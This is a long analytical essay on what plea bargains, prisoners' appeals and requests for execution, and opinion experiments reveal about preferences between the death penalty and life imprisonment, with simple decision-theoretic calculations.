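Voters had twice refused to make almost exactly this change. Their decision has the force of law, and they knew what the alternative was. But the last vote was ten years old, and a modest change of opinion could reverse a result of 53% to 47%. Only a survey could measure what Californians think now, including those who don't vote, and it could offer them any alternative. But its result could depend on how it was conducted, because telephone and online answers differ by about ten points, more than the margin in either repeal vote. For most of the 548, jurors had chosen death, often decades ago,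 after hearing the evidence about their crimes in far more detail than any voter or respondent. Those jurors had been selected through questioning that removed the death penalty's firmest opponents.

Much of the apparent conflict between these sources goes away once we ask who was choosing, when, and between what. Without changing how she ranks the punishments, a Californian could tell Pew that she favours the death penalty, tell Gallup that life without parole is usually better, vote against repeal because she wants to keep execution for mass murderers, and vote for life as a juror in an ordinary robbery-murder case.

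Hood's Malaysian respondents are harder to explain that way. In the same interview, they said that every murderer should be sentenced to death and then chose prison for some of the murderers he described, and no ranking fits both answers. Hood treats the judgments about particular cases as the better guide, and he may be right, since people find it easier to think about a case than about a general law. But a respondent who compared her two answers might decide that she had been too lenient in the cases where she chose prison, and want to keep the law as it was.

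## Prisoners' own choices between life and death

Unlike voters and jurors, who decide about somebody else's life, defendants and prisoners sometimes decide about their own. Court records often preserve what they did, what alternatives they had and what reasons they gave.

### Pleading guilty to avoid execution

In July 2025, Bryan Kohberger pleaded guilty to murdering four University of Idaho students. In return, prosecutors stopped seeking the death penalty. He accepted life without parole and gave up his right to appeal.

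A defendant who makes this bargain gives up any chance of acquittal in order to escape the chance of execution, which puts a lower limit on how much he values a life sentence. Let execution be worth 0 to him, a life sentence $L$ and freedom $F$. Suppose he believes that a trial would lead to freedom with probability $a$, to execution with probability $d$, and otherwise to a life sentence. Pleading guilty is at least as good for him if

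$$L \ge aF + (1 - a - d)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{L}{F} \ge \frac{a}{a + d}.$$

If he thinks he has a 5% chance of acquittal and a 20% chance of execution, and pleads guilty anyway, he values a life sentence at least a fifth as much as freedom. If he thinks acquittal is impossible, his plea shows only that he doesn't rank death above life in prison. (A guilty plea without a bargain shows even less, since Scott Mink pleaded guilty in Ohio and then asked for a death sentence.)

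In *Does the Threat of the Death Penalty Affect Plea Bargaining*, Kuziemko (2006) measured how defendants responded when New York restored the death penalty in 1995. She compared murder defendants with people arrested for rape, robbery or burglary, who also faced long sentences but not execution. This comparison alone couldn't separate the effect of the death penalty from the effect of the new governor's general toughness on murder. But district attorneys in some places, including Manhattan, refused to seek death sentences, while those in Brooklyn and Queens were willing to. A change caused by the governor's toughness should have appeared in both kinds of county.

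Her analysis covers 145,894 felony cases. Relative to the other defendants, murder defendants became 2.8 percentage points more likely to plead guilty to the original charge after 1995, when the average rate was about 10.6%. They became about 4 points less likely to plead guilty to a lesser charge, which is usually the better deal. The overall rate of guilty pleas didn't measurably change. The rise in pleas to the original charge was concentrated in counties that used the death penalty, but the comparison between counties was inconclusive for pleas to lesser charges.

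Defendants accepted worse plea deals but did not accept deals more often. Prosecutors are partly responsible for the worse terms, because a prosecutor who can threaten death has less reason to offer a lesser charge. Still, the defendants could have refused and gone to trial. Kuziemko thinks her figures understate the effect on defendants who faced a possible death sentence, since most of the murder defendants in her data were not eligible for one.

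Other figures cover only defendants whom prosecutors had formally notified that they might seek death. According to the Gotham Gazette, New York prosecutors filed 58 of these notices after 1995, and 27 ended in a plea bargain for life without parole. The Death Penalty Information Center reports Sherod Thaxton's finding that the threat of death kept about two in ten such defendants in Georgia from going to trial between 1993 and 2000. Defendants in New York had an unusually clear choice because, as *Hynes v. Tomei* explains, the state's law allowed a death sentence only after a jury trial, so a guilty plea removed the risk entirely. New York executed nobody under the 1995 law, so these defendants gave up their trials to avoid an execution that would not have happened, and their pleas are evidence of what they feared given what they believed at the time.

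If potential murderers also fear execution more than life imprisonment, the death penalty might reduce murder rates. A 2012 review by the US National Research Council concluded that the research didn't show whether the death penalty lowers murder rates, raises them or makes no difference. Most of the studies left out the prison sentences that murderers would otherwise get, so they couldn't isolate the effect of execution, and they relied on untested assumptions about how likely potential murderers think they are to be executed. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2006 that researchers sometimes got contradictory results from the same data. Kuziemko adds that deterrence requires people to be informed and rational at the moment of the crime, whereas a defendant considering a plea has had weeks to think and a lawyer to advise him. *Life Sentence or Death Penalty?* (Saracino, 2026)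 still relies on a 2013 review by Daniel Nagin, which found more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Even a reliable finding of no deterrence wouldn't show that potential murderers are indifferent between the two sentences, because someone who doesn't expect to be caught has no reason to compare them.

### Asking to stay on death row

Most prisoners sentenced to death keep fighting the sentence, but this is weaker evidence of a wish to live than accepting a plea bargain. Lawyers often keep filing appeals unless the prisoner stops them, so continuing requires little from him, much as employees stayed in a retirement plan that had enrolled them automatically. An appeal may also bring a new trial or even release, so a prisoner may pursue it because he wants to be free, whatever he thinks of life in prison.

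Federal prisoners reacted in opposite ways when President Biden commuted 37 of the 40 federal death sentences to life without parole on 23 December 2024. Donald Trump was about to take office and had indicated that he would resume federal executions, of which there had been 13 in his first term. *Death Is Different* (Quandt 2025) reports that Rejon Taylor, one of the 37, said he was "overjoyed and grateful". But on 30 December, Shannon Agofsky and Len Davis filed handwritten petitions asking a federal court to block their commutations.

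Agofsky was serving a life sentence for the 1989 murder of a bank president when he killed another prisoner, Luther Plant, in 2001. He received a death sentence in 2004. Andone reports in *They were sentenced to death. But they don't want President Biden's commutation* that Agofsky says he is innocent of the first murder and that he killed Plant in self-defence. He was challenging his conviction and death sentence, and feared that with a commutation he would lose the "heightened scrutiny" that courts are supposed to give capital cases.

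Lawyers mattered to him too. Federal prisoners sentenced to death have a right to appointed lawyers at every stage. The Criminal Law Practitioner explains that prisoners serving life without parole have no such right when they file a habeas corpus petition, a later challenge to the legality of their imprisonment. These advantages may be smaller than they look. Closer scrutiny doesn't necessarily make success more likely, according to NBC Washington's *Two death row inmates reject Biden's commutation of their life sentences*, and Quandt cites legal experts who think the extra protections mostly make the system look careful.

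An observer who knew only that Agofsky had asked to keep his death sentence might conclude that he preferred death to prison. But keeping the sentence gave him a chance of execution together with what he thought was a better chance of freedom. Suppose that it raised his chance of freedom by $g$ and carried a chance $e$ of execution, with life in prison as the outcome otherwise. Using the same values as before, he should keep the death sentence if

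$$g(F - L) > eL.$$

Suppose a prisoner values freedom at 10 and death at 0, and has a 30% chance of being executed if he keeps his death sentence. If he values life in prison at 2, he should keep the sentence as long as it raises his chance of freedom by more than 7.5 percentage points. If he values life in prison at 5, it would have to raise that chance by more than 30 points. If he thinks life in prison is worse than death, he should keep the sentence even if it doesn't raise his chance of freedom.

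His wife, Laura Agofsky, told CNN that he had no "death wish" and that he was acting from "his will to live a life in freedom". She also said that neither of them thought life in prison was worth living. Both remarks can be true, because he could rank freedom first, death second and life in prison last. They don't show whether he would have risked execution without the hope of release.

Davis was a New Orleans police officer who arranged the murder of Kim Groves in 1994, after she had filed a brutality complaint against him. Like Agofsky, he says he is innocent, but he had no other litigation pending at the time in which a court might have given him closer scrutiny. He argued instead that a death sentence would "draw attention to the overwhelming misconduct" in his prosecution.

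The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana ruled against both men on 17 January 2025. Its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Dismissing Action* (2025) relies on *Biddle v. Perovich* (1927), in which the Supreme Court held that a president can commute a death sentence without the prisoner's consent. The lawyer the court had appointed for both men conceded that the court had no power to help them. Neither man agreed with her view of her duties, and Davis objected to the concession. The court overruled his objection and dismissed his case as well.

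Judges can't review a commutation as long as the president doesn't increase the sentence, so it matters whether life without parole is a lighter sentence than death. *Biddle* settles this with a general rule: "By common understanding imprisonment for life is a less penalty than death." The rule reflects how most people rank the two, and probably how most of the 37 prisoners did. It doesn't account for a prisoner who considers death the lighter sentence, but *Biddle* also holds that commutations serve the public's welfare and don't depend on what the prisoner wants.

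The U.S. Supreme Court's *Shannon Wayne Agofsky, Applicant v. Deanna Baysore, Warden* (2026) shows that Agofsky has continued to litigate. In April 2026, a federal defender obtained more time to bring the Court a separate challenge concerning his non-capital sentences. His continued litigation fits his account of why he wanted the death sentence, and the defender's involvement suggests that he had overestimated how much legal help he would lose. His wife had called the commutation "a very black day", but she was reassured once they learned that his lawyers would stay on.

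### What California's condemned prisoners thought of abolition

Before Californians voted in 2012 on Proposition 34, the first of their two repeal measures, the Campaign to End the Death Penalty sent surveys to more than 200 of the 725 people on the state's death row. The Nation's *Life Without Parole* reports that 50 replied and 47 of them opposed the measure.

The response rate was below 25%, and prisoners with strong objections may have been more likely to reply. Depending on the views of those who didn't answer, the share of surveyed prisoners who opposed the measure could be anywhere from under a quarter to nearly all. The survey doesn't establish that most of death row was against abolition, but it shows that at least 47 people facing execution opposed a measure that would have removed the threat.

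Proposition 34 would have taken away California death row prisoners' right to state-appointed lawyers for habeas corpus petitions. Its supporters said that prisoners with strong claims of innocence would still get lawyers, but few prisoners could have shown that they had such a claim. California had executed only 13 people since 1976, and at that rate it would have taken about 2,000 years to execute everyone on death row. For many of these prisoners, a death sentence meant a small risk of execution and a lawyer who might one day get them out. One wrote that he would rather be executed than lose his opportunities for appeal.

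The lawyer who wrote the article had represented death row prisoners for more than 20 years. He thinks that most of his clients prefer even a life with almost no freedom to death, partly because they hope to be released. After he won life sentences for some clients who had wanted him to fight for them, they said he had betrayed them. They had apparently pursued their appeals for the chance of something better than a life sentence.

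If the 47 had been able to vote, their ballots would have counted for the same side as those of Californians who wanted them dead. Someone inferring preferences from the ballots alone couldn't have told the two groups apart.

### The volunteers

Some prisoners seek execution itself. *Killing the Willing* (Blume, 2005) begins with Blume's client Robert South, whose inoperable brain tumour disturbed his sleep and gave him severe headaches. South had also suffered severe abuse as a child and had flashbacks of it every day. After almost a decade on death row, he said he was "tired" and wanted to give up his appeals.

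South's decision to die can't be explained by a hopeless appeal, as such decisions often can. Blume thought South would almost certainly get a new sentencing trial and could well receive a life sentence. Blume considered the decision suicidal but not irrational, and he argued in court that South was not competent to make it. The court disagreed, correctly in Blume's view. At South's request, Blume held his hand during the execution.

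Other volunteers had different reasons. The lawyer writing in The Nation fought the requests of two clients who were mentally ill, but regarded several others as perfectly rational. The others didn't want to spend six to fifteen years on appeals and then be executed anyway. Scott Dozier, who asked a Nevada judge for execution in 2016, told The Marshall Project, "I just would rather be dead than do this." Nevada couldn't get the usual drugs, and courts delayed his execution while they considered a new mixture. He killed himself in January 2019. He had sought death in two ways, more than two years apart, so it is hard to dismiss his request as a passing mood.

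Blume counted 106 volunteers among the first 885 executions after *Gregg v. Georgia*, or 12%, and the share has since fallen to about a tenth. He found that 88% of the volunteers he studied had struggled with mental illness, substance abuse or both. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Research Examines Those Who Volunteer for Execution* reports that 14 of his cases involved schizophrenia, at least 23 depression or bipolar disorder, and 10 post-traumatic stress disorder. At least 30 of the volunteers had attempted suicide before.

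The 88% figure doesn't show that illness makes people volunteer, because mental illness and addiction are common among all prisoners sentenced to death. Showing that would require comparing volunteers with prisoners who kept appealing. The data on race are more informative because they compare volunteers with everyone sentenced to death. In the Death Penalty Information Center's *Death-Sentenced Prisoners Volunteer for Execution at Ten Times Civilian Suicide Rate* (2024), white men account for about 46% of death sentences but 84% of volunteers, while Black men account for 41% of death sentences and only 5% of volunteers. White men are also overrepresented among suicides in the general population, and nobody has a good explanation of the racial gap in either group. Prison conditions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap among volunteers, and the similarity to suicide supports Blume's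 view that many volunteers are suicidal.

The "ten times" in that report's title is less persuasive. It compares 137 volunteers a year per 100,000 prisoners on death row with 14.2 suicides a year per 100,000 people in the United States, although the general population includes many children and a much smaller share of people with serious mental illness. The volunteer rate is close to the suicide rate on death row, about 130 according to the report. But the volunteer rate counts only executions that took place, so it depends on how readily states carry them out. It excludes Dozier, and it can't include Aubrey Trail, who has asked for execution in Nebraska, while the state says it has no drugs to execute him.

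### Competent to choose

The test of whether a prisoner is mentally competent to abandon his appeals comes from *Rees v. Peyton* (1966). The Supreme Court told a lower court to determine whether a Virginia prisoner had the "capacity to appreciate his position and make a rational choice", or whether he had a mental disorder that might substantially affect that capacity.

According to the Death Penalty Information Center, courts in practice require little more than that prisoners understand what giving up their appeals will mean. Derrick Dearman, who had been suicidal since early childhood and had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder with psychotic features, wrote to Alabama officials in 2024 asking for an execution date. A court let him waive his appeals without holding a competency hearing, and Alabama executed him that October.

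A prisoner can also understand that he will die and still be wrong about what he is escaping. Stephen Vrabel had schizophrenia and believed that his lawyers were spies working against him. An Ohio court found him competent to waive his appeals, and the state executed him in 2004. Joseph Corcoran, whom Indiana executed in December 2024, believed that prison guards were torturing him with an ultrasound machine. If he wanted to die to stop the torture, his choice followed sensibly from a false belief and doesn't show that he preferred death to the life he really had. The competence test requires a rational choice, but a prisoner can reason well from a delusion.

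Blume instead objects that the test ignores motive. He thinks a volunteer can plausibly be seen either as a client making a legal decision, in which case only his competence matters, or as a person asking the state to help him commit suicide. Most states forbid assisting a suicide, however rational the person's reasons. Blume therefore proposes that courts ask why the prisoner wants to give up his appeals. Under his proposal, a mentally healthy prisoner could do so if he accepts that his punishment is just, but not if he is using the death penalty to end his life.

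Blume's rule would require the court to extract the prisoner's preference as well as check whether he can form one. This is hard because behaviour alone can't separate wants from beliefs and mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, and because the prisoner would have a reason to mislead anyone who asked. In his final statement, Travis Mullis, whom Texas executed in September 2024 after he gave up his appeals, described what he had done as including "assisted suicide". A prisoner in his position who knew about Blume's rule would do better to say that he deserved to die.

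A prisoner's motives can also be mixed. He may believe that his sentence is just and also be tired of living, and it isn't obvious how a court could find out which motive was decisive, or whether he knows this himself.

### Changing their minds

According to the Death Penalty Information Center, defence lawyers report that nearly all prisoners sentenced to death consider giving up their appeals at some point, and that most change their minds, partly because their lawyers encourage them to continue. Blume writes that for every volunteer who was executed, numerous others took steps to waive their appeals and then changed their minds. These are the impressions of people who work to keep such prisoners alive, and they may remember their successes more readily. They could still be right that reversals are common.

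A reversal doesn't by itself show which of the two decisions was the mistake. A prisoner may have been depressed when he volunteered, or a persuasive lawyer may have worn him down afterwards. Reversals matter because execution is the only one of the two choices that is permanent. A prisoner who decides to keep appealing can still ask for death the next year.

This asymmetry can turn a small amount of wavering into a large chance of death. Suppose that a prisoner has an independent 10% chance of asking for execution at each of ten yearly reviews, and that the state carries out the first request immediately. The chance that he is executed at some point is

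$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

At any one review he would choose to live nine times out of ten, yet he will probably be executed. If the state instead waited until he asked to die at two reviews in a row, his chance of execution would fall to about 8%. The delay would make little difference to someone who steadily wanted to die, apart from an additional year in prison, which is what a person like Dozier wanted to avoid.

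Moods last longer than this model assumes. A prisoner who asks for death during a bad year is more likely than the average prisoner to ask the next year too, so a second request is weaker evidence of a settled wish than the calculation suggests.

### Wanting to live and choosing to die

Dozier said he would rather be dead than live as he was living, but he didn't say he would prefer death whatever the conditions.

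A prisoner like him may want both to stay alive and to stop suffering. If death is the only way to stop suffering, he can't have both, and he may choose death because the suffering is very bad. His choice doesn't mean he has no wish to live, since he would end the suffering another way if he could. On this view, the proper response to a volunteer is to treat his pain, or move him out of solitary confinement, and then see what he wants.

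But an observer could use the same reasoning to overrule almost any choice, by claiming that the person really wanted the rejected option without its drawbacks. The observer could also apply it to a prisoner who keeps appealing. That prisoner may long for his suffering to end and be held back only by a fear of dying, so a sufficiently confident observer might propose to cure him of the fear. If the observer decides which wants to honour and which to treat as symptoms of bad circumstances, the prisoner's own choice no longer counts for much.

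Treating preferences as comparisons removes part of the disagreement. A volunteer may rank a bearable life above death, and death above the life he has now. These preferences are consistent, and his choice is evidence only about the second. His preference for a bearable life gives others a good reason to offer him one. It doesn't show that he would rather keep his present life than die, so it can't justify refusing his request without changing anything else.

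There may still be a case for delay if his conditions could improve. Suppose that death is worth 0 to him, a bearable future 10, and a future like the present −5. If the chance of improvement is $r$, then living on is better for him, by his own ranking, when

$$10r - 5(1 - r) > 0,$$

which means when $r$ is greater than one third. An observer who thinks that the chance is higher can disagree with his decision without disputing any of his wants. The disagreement is then about a prediction, such as whether a treatment will work or whether he will adapt to a life sentence. For South, who had an inoperable tumour and had been living with the effects of abuse since childhood, the chance may well have been low.

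Saracino thinks states should give more weight to a prisoner's own decision. He proposes that countries without the death penalty let anyone sentenced to life without parole choose at conviction to be executed instead. He argues that an extra option can't reduce a prisoner's autonomy, even if prison conditions are good and few people take it. He considers an objection from the philosopher David Velleman, who compares someone who chooses suicide for the sake of autonomy to a stick of dynamite that fulfils its nature by blowing itself up. Saracino replies that autonomy isn't measured by how many choices a person makes. If it were, a slave who chose between gruel and bread every day for a century would be more autonomous than someone who had lived freely until 60 and then chose death over prison.

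Such a system would show how prisoners rank death and life imprisonment more directly than any existing one. It wouldn't isolate that comparison completely, because a prisoner who chose death would also give up the chance of being cleared on a later appeal. Saracino accepts this loss as part of what the prisoner knowingly chooses. He also assumes that nobody coerces the prisoner, and by coercion he means the use or threat of physical force.

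That definition of coercion leaves out the conditions the prisoner would live in if he refused. One of Saracino's arguments for the proposal is that an execution costs less than decades of imprisonment. A government that adopted the proposal would save money each time a prisoner chose death, and it would also decide how bearable to make the prisons.

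## Experiments that inform people or ask them again

When a prisoner drops his appeals and later resumes them, it is hard to tell what changed his mind, because his health, lawyer and living conditions may all have changed in the meantime. Researchers have more control over what members of the public learn. They can ask people about the death penalty, give them information and ask again. Most of these experiments test a claim that Justice Thurgood Marshall made in 1972.

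### What Marshall claimed

In *Furman v. Georgia*, Marshall thought that polls were of limited use in deciding whether a punishment is cruel and unusual. He asked instead whether "fully informed" people would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". This appeal to informed preferences is less demanding than the ones philosophers usually make, because Marshall didn't require people to reason well. His test depends on the "predictable subjective, emotional reactions of informed citizens", so someone who learned how executions work and simply felt revolted would count.

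One could object that people who know little about the death penalty have chosen not to learn more, and that this choice also shows what they care about. Marshall argued that the choice only counts if people know what they are ignoring.

Researchers have turned Marshall's opinion into three hypotheses: Americans know almost nothing about capital punishment, informed people would reject it, and information won't change the minds of those who support it as retribution. The third is stronger than anything he wrote. Marshall said that a desire for retribution "might influence" people's moral views, but he couldn't believe that Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance", and he expected most of them to reject the death penalty once they had the facts. If retributivists in an experiment don't change their minds, the result supports the researchers' third hypothesis but counts against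 Marshall's own prediction.

The exception for retributivists could also make the claim impossible to refute if researchers decided afterwards that all the people who hadn't changed their minds must want retribution. Several of the studies avoid this by measuring people's belief in retribution at the start.

By 1976 most states had passed new death penalty laws. Marshall, in *Gregg v Georgia*, admitted that these laws had a significant bearing on what Americans found acceptable. But he didn't think they settled the matter, because his test concerned what informed citizens would think.

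### An hour, two weeks and a month

Vidmar and Sarat (1976) reported the first test in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. They randomly chose 181 residents of Amherst, Massachusetts. Some read an essay on deterrence, some read one on discrimination, botched executions and life on death row, and others read a combination of the two. A control group read about another subject. Clarke, Lambert and Whitt (2001), in *Executing the Innocent*, report that support for the death penalty fell substantially, but not enough to produce a majority against it. People who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their views.

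This is one of the few tests that used a random sample of adults instead of students. But it lasted only an hour, which left no time for reflection. The essays also gave only the case against executions, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the facts and how much from hearing one side.

In 1981 Neil Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer gave Canadian students two weeks to read and discuss similar material. The study was small, with 39 students, only 21 of whom did the reading. Among those 21, opponents rose from seven (33%) to fifteen (71%), the largest effect in this literature. Supporters fell from ten to five and undecided students from four to one.

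The criminologist Robert Bohm thought that these experiments were too short to inform anyone fully. Between 1985 and 1988 he taught a course on the death penalty at a university in Alabama, with 40 hours of classes over four weeks. It covered Supreme Court cases, deterrence, cost, wrongful convictions, discrimination, religion and retribution. Bohm and his colleagues compared 190 students who took the course with 82 taking other courses. Support fell modestly among those who took the course, and most of them still favoured the death penalty at the end.

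Results varied a good deal between years. Kennedy-Kollar (2008), in *The Effect of Biased Information on the Malleability of Death Penalty Opinion*, reports that support in the 1987 class fell from 82% to 56%, or 13 fewer supporters in a class of 50. In 1988 it fell only from 62% to 57%, and a comparison class studying something else showed a similar fall. Bohm suspected that students had been reluctant to change their minds in 1988 because he had asked them to state their opinions publicly. He had comparison classes only in 1985 and 1988, so there was none for the most impressive result, in 1987.

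In a later study, Bohm and two colleagues compared 38 students on a death penalty course in North Carolina with 68 on an introductory course. General support for the death penalty fell by too little to rule out chance, but students became significantly more willing to accept life without parole as an alternative. Information can apparently change how people rank the death penalty against life without parole, while barely changing their answer to a question that mentions only the death penalty.

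### Who moves, and how far

The studies differ on whether information changes retributivists' views. In Bohm's Alabama classes, students who scored low on a retribution scale became less supportive of the death penalty, while those who scored high didn't change significantly. Cochran and Chamlin (2005), in *Can Information Change Public Opinion?*, studied 70 students on a six-week course in Florida and found that retributivists were no more resistant to change than other students. Lee, Bohm and Pazzani (2014), in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion*, used a comparison class and found that neither high nor low scorers changed, even though the students began the course knowing little. Each group had so few students that chance probably explains some of the disagreement.

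The recent studies are more favourable to Marshall, but the effects are small. Harmon, Falco and Taylor (2022), in *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition*, tested 122 students before and after a semester-long course at a Catholic university in the Northeast, with no comparison class. The average score on a knowledge test rose from 49% to 64%. Average opposition, measured with 11 questions about different kinds of murder, rose from 30.3 to 32.45, an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The students' willingness to witness or take part in an execution didn't change significantly.

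*Does depth of information matter?* (Harmon, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared students who took a full course on the death penalty, students who spent one week on it in an introductory course, and sociology students who learned nothing about it, 168 people in all. Knowledge and opposition to the death penalty were more likely to increase among those who took the full course. This is some evidence that a longer course has more effect, and it might explain why short experiments find so little. But students who sign up for a semester on the death penalty may be more willing to rethink their views than those who get a week of it in a general course.

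Savon (2005), in *The Effect Of Knowledge Gain On Capital Punishment*, studied the same question within a single class and found that students who learned the most also reported less support for the death penalty. Knowledge may reduce support, or students who already had doubts may have worked harder on a course that gave many reasons to doubt.

### Who chooses the facts

None of these students was "fully informed". After a semester, those in the 2022 study still got about a third of the knowledge questions wrong. A defender of Marshall can always say that a better course would have changed more minds, and there is no agreed level of knowledge that would rule out this reply.

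It is also unclear what a better course would contain. Marshall listed claims he thought would be decisive, including that the death penalty deters no better than life imprisonment and that released murderers almost always obey the law. Research hasn't settled the claim about deterrence, so a teacher who presented it as established would be overstating the evidence. The claim about released murderers has little bearing on a choice between execution and life without parole.

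Some items on the knowledge tests aren't purely factual either. On the test Harmon and colleagues used, one correct answer was to agree that societies often abolish the death penalty as they evolve. Students who agreed were more opposed to the death penalty, but someone who already thinks executions are backward will find that statement easier to accept. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that some items are partly subjective.

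A fact can matter to people for reasons Marshall didn't expect. Clarke and colleagues argue that retributivists should care about wrongful convictions, because an innocent person doesn't deserve to be executed. In their small pilot study, most people who read about innocent prisoners on death row became slightly less supportive of the death penalty, and only a few changed dramatically. Harmon's 2022 study found no significant link between knowing about innocence and opposing the death penalty, even though the students' course spent a whole unit on the subject. These results may not conflict, because Clarke and colleagues compared people before and after reading, while Harmon's study compared students who knew certain facts with students who didn't.

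Teachers can influence answers without meaning to. The instructor in the 2022 study tried hard to hide her position, presented both sides and told students their opinions wouldn't affect their grades. She and her co-authors think this neutrality may be why opinions moved so little. If so, some of the larger effects in other studies may have come from students learning what their teacher thought.

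### One-sided lectures

Kennedy-Kollar's own experiment used one-sided lectures instead of neutral ones. Her subjects were 187 undergraduates in ten sections of an introductory course at John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York. Some heard only arguments for the death penalty, and the rest heard only arguments against it. They answered the same questions before and after the lecture, and she scored their support from 1 to 4.

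| Starting view and lecture | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents, lecture in favour | 62 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Opponents, lecture against | 69 | 1.95 | 2.08 |
| Supporters, lecture in favour | 32 | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| Supporters, lecture against | 23 | 2.99 | 2.90 |

Opponents became less opposed whichever lecture they heard, and supporters didn't change significantly. The published version, *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis* (Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery, 2010), concludes that the data support the opposite of Marshall's hypothesis.

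That conclusion seems too strong. She sorted students by their first answers, and some of those with low scores will have answered lower than they normally would. Such students tend to score higher the second time, even if nothing has happened in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, could explain why support rose more among opponents than among supporters. But it doesn't change the overall average, so it can't explain why average support rose by 0.12 after the lecture in favour and by 0.09 after the lecture against. Perhaps an hour of thinking about murder makes people harsher, or perhaps people answer differently when they see a question again. We can't tell without a group that heard no lecture.

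The comparison between the two lectures is more reliable. The two rises differ by 0.03 points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. So the experiment mostly shows that the content of a single lecture made little difference.

Among the opponents who heard the case in favour, 23 had agreed with at least two statements endorsing retribution. Their support rose by 0.35, against 0.10 for the others, and about 30% of them also became less worried about executing the innocent. These results hint that they may always have thought murderers deserve to die, but opposed the death penalty because they didn't trust the courts to identify the guilty. If the lecture reassured them about the courts, their opinion of the policy could change without any change in what they wanted from it.

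### When informed opinions fade

*More than ten years after* (Bohm and Vogel, 2004) followed 120 of Bohm's former students who had taken the course in 1988 or 1989. Their support for the death penalty fell during the course, returned to its starting level within two to three years, and was slightly above that level after ten. Fewer people answered the later surveys, with 106 responding in 1990 and 69 in 1999.

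Another teacher, Marla Sandys, found no such rebound a year after a course in which students led many of the discussions. Her class had only 23 students, and a year may be too short for the rebound to appear. Support was also rising across the country until 1994, so some of Bohm's students may have drifted back because national opinion was moving that way. Bohm and Vogel conclude that classroom knowledge may not be an effective way to change most people's opinions in the long run.

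Suppose a student favours the death penalty in January, opposes it in May after the course, and favours it again three years later. Which opinion counts as her preference depends on why she changed back.

She may have forgotten what she learned. Kennedy-Kollar reports that in one of Bohm's follow-ups, more students agreed after the course than before it that the quality of a defendant's lawyer affects whether he gets a death sentence, but the number later fell back. If the student no longer believes that the lawyer's quality matters, her later opinion doesn't meet Marshall's standard for an informed one, and her opinion in May is the better guide to her informed preference.

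But she may remember everything she learned and have decided that it matters less than she thought. A month with Bohm and interested classmates could have made some arguments seem stronger than they did later. In that case, her later opinion is the more considered one, and her opinion in May was a passing effect of the course.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by testing former students' knowledge as well as their opinions, and then reminding them of what they had forgotten. If a short reminder brought back their opposition, forgetting would be the likely explanation. Even then, someone predicting how a former student will vote should use her current opinion, not the one she would hold after a reminder.

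### Mixed evidence about deterrence

Marshall expected information to move people towards the same conclusion. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) is the best-known evidence against this. Its authors, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The researchers swapped the results for half the students, so that neither method always supported the same side.

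Students thought the study that supported their view was better conducted and more convincing. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more supportive, and opponents more opposed.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a supporter thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the death penalty deters murder, and an opponent thinks they are 4 to 1 that it doesn't. If each study is three times as likely to get its result when that result is true, the supporter should multiply her odds by 3 for one study and divide them by 3 for the other:

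$$4 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 4.$$

She ends where she began, and so does the opponent. Balanced evidence gives two fair-minded people no reason to converge. Now suppose that each finds faults in the unwelcome study and divides by only 1.5. The supporter's odds become

$$4 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{1.5} = 8,$$

and the opponent's become 8 to 1 in the other direction.

Someone with good grounds for a belief should suspect that a study contradicting it has a flaw. But they make a mistake if they use the belief to dismiss the half of the evidence that contradicts it and then treat the other half as new support.

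Later studies have weakened the evidence for polarisation. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how their attitudes had changed, instead of comparing ratings from before and after. In 1993 Arthur Miller and colleagues found polarisation when they asked people to report their own change, but not when they measured attitudes directly. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three survey experiments, one on deterrence and the death penalty, and randomly assigned people to different evidence. They found no sign that people moved away from evidence they disliked. If anything, both sides moved slightly towards what they had read.

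People do seem to judge evidence more favorably when it supports their views, but this bias doesn't usually drive them further apart. That is better for Marshall's argument, which needed only enough supporters to change their minds. The two sides still don't converge, because groups that each move a little in the same direction stay about as far apart as they were.

### Asking again without new information

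Anyone studying changes of opinion also needs to know how often people change their answers when nobody has told them anything. The General Social Survey, a large academic survey of American adults, asks whether people favour the death penalty for murder. Between 2006 and 2014 it interviewed groups of people three times, two years apart. Having three interviews helps to separate careless answers from real changes of mind. Carelessness weakens the link between any two interviews by the same amount, however far apart they are, while real change weakens it more over a longer gap. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on, a standard estimate of reliability is

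$$\frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}.$$

In a made-up example, answers to a question correlate at 0.72 across each two-year gap and 0.65 across four years, which gives a reliability of about 0.8, where 1 would mean no random error. *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey* (Michael Hout and Orestes Hastings, 2016) estimated the reliability of 293 of the survey's questions, and about 45% scored above 0.7. Factual questions were generally more reliable than opinion questions.

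Suppose that a yes-or-no question about the death penalty has a reliability of 0.8 and that 65% of people say yes. The share who give different answers on two occasions, with no real change of mind, is then

$$2 \times 0.65 \times 0.35 \times (1 - 0.8) \approx 0.09.$$

In a class of 50, four or five students would switch for no particular reason. Their switches would partly cancel, typically changing the number of supporters by about two. Bohm's 1988 class of 55 had a net loss of about three supporters, which is hardly distinguishable from this. His 1987 loss of 13 is much too large to be explained this way, so something else must have changed those students' answers, though it may not have been the facts.

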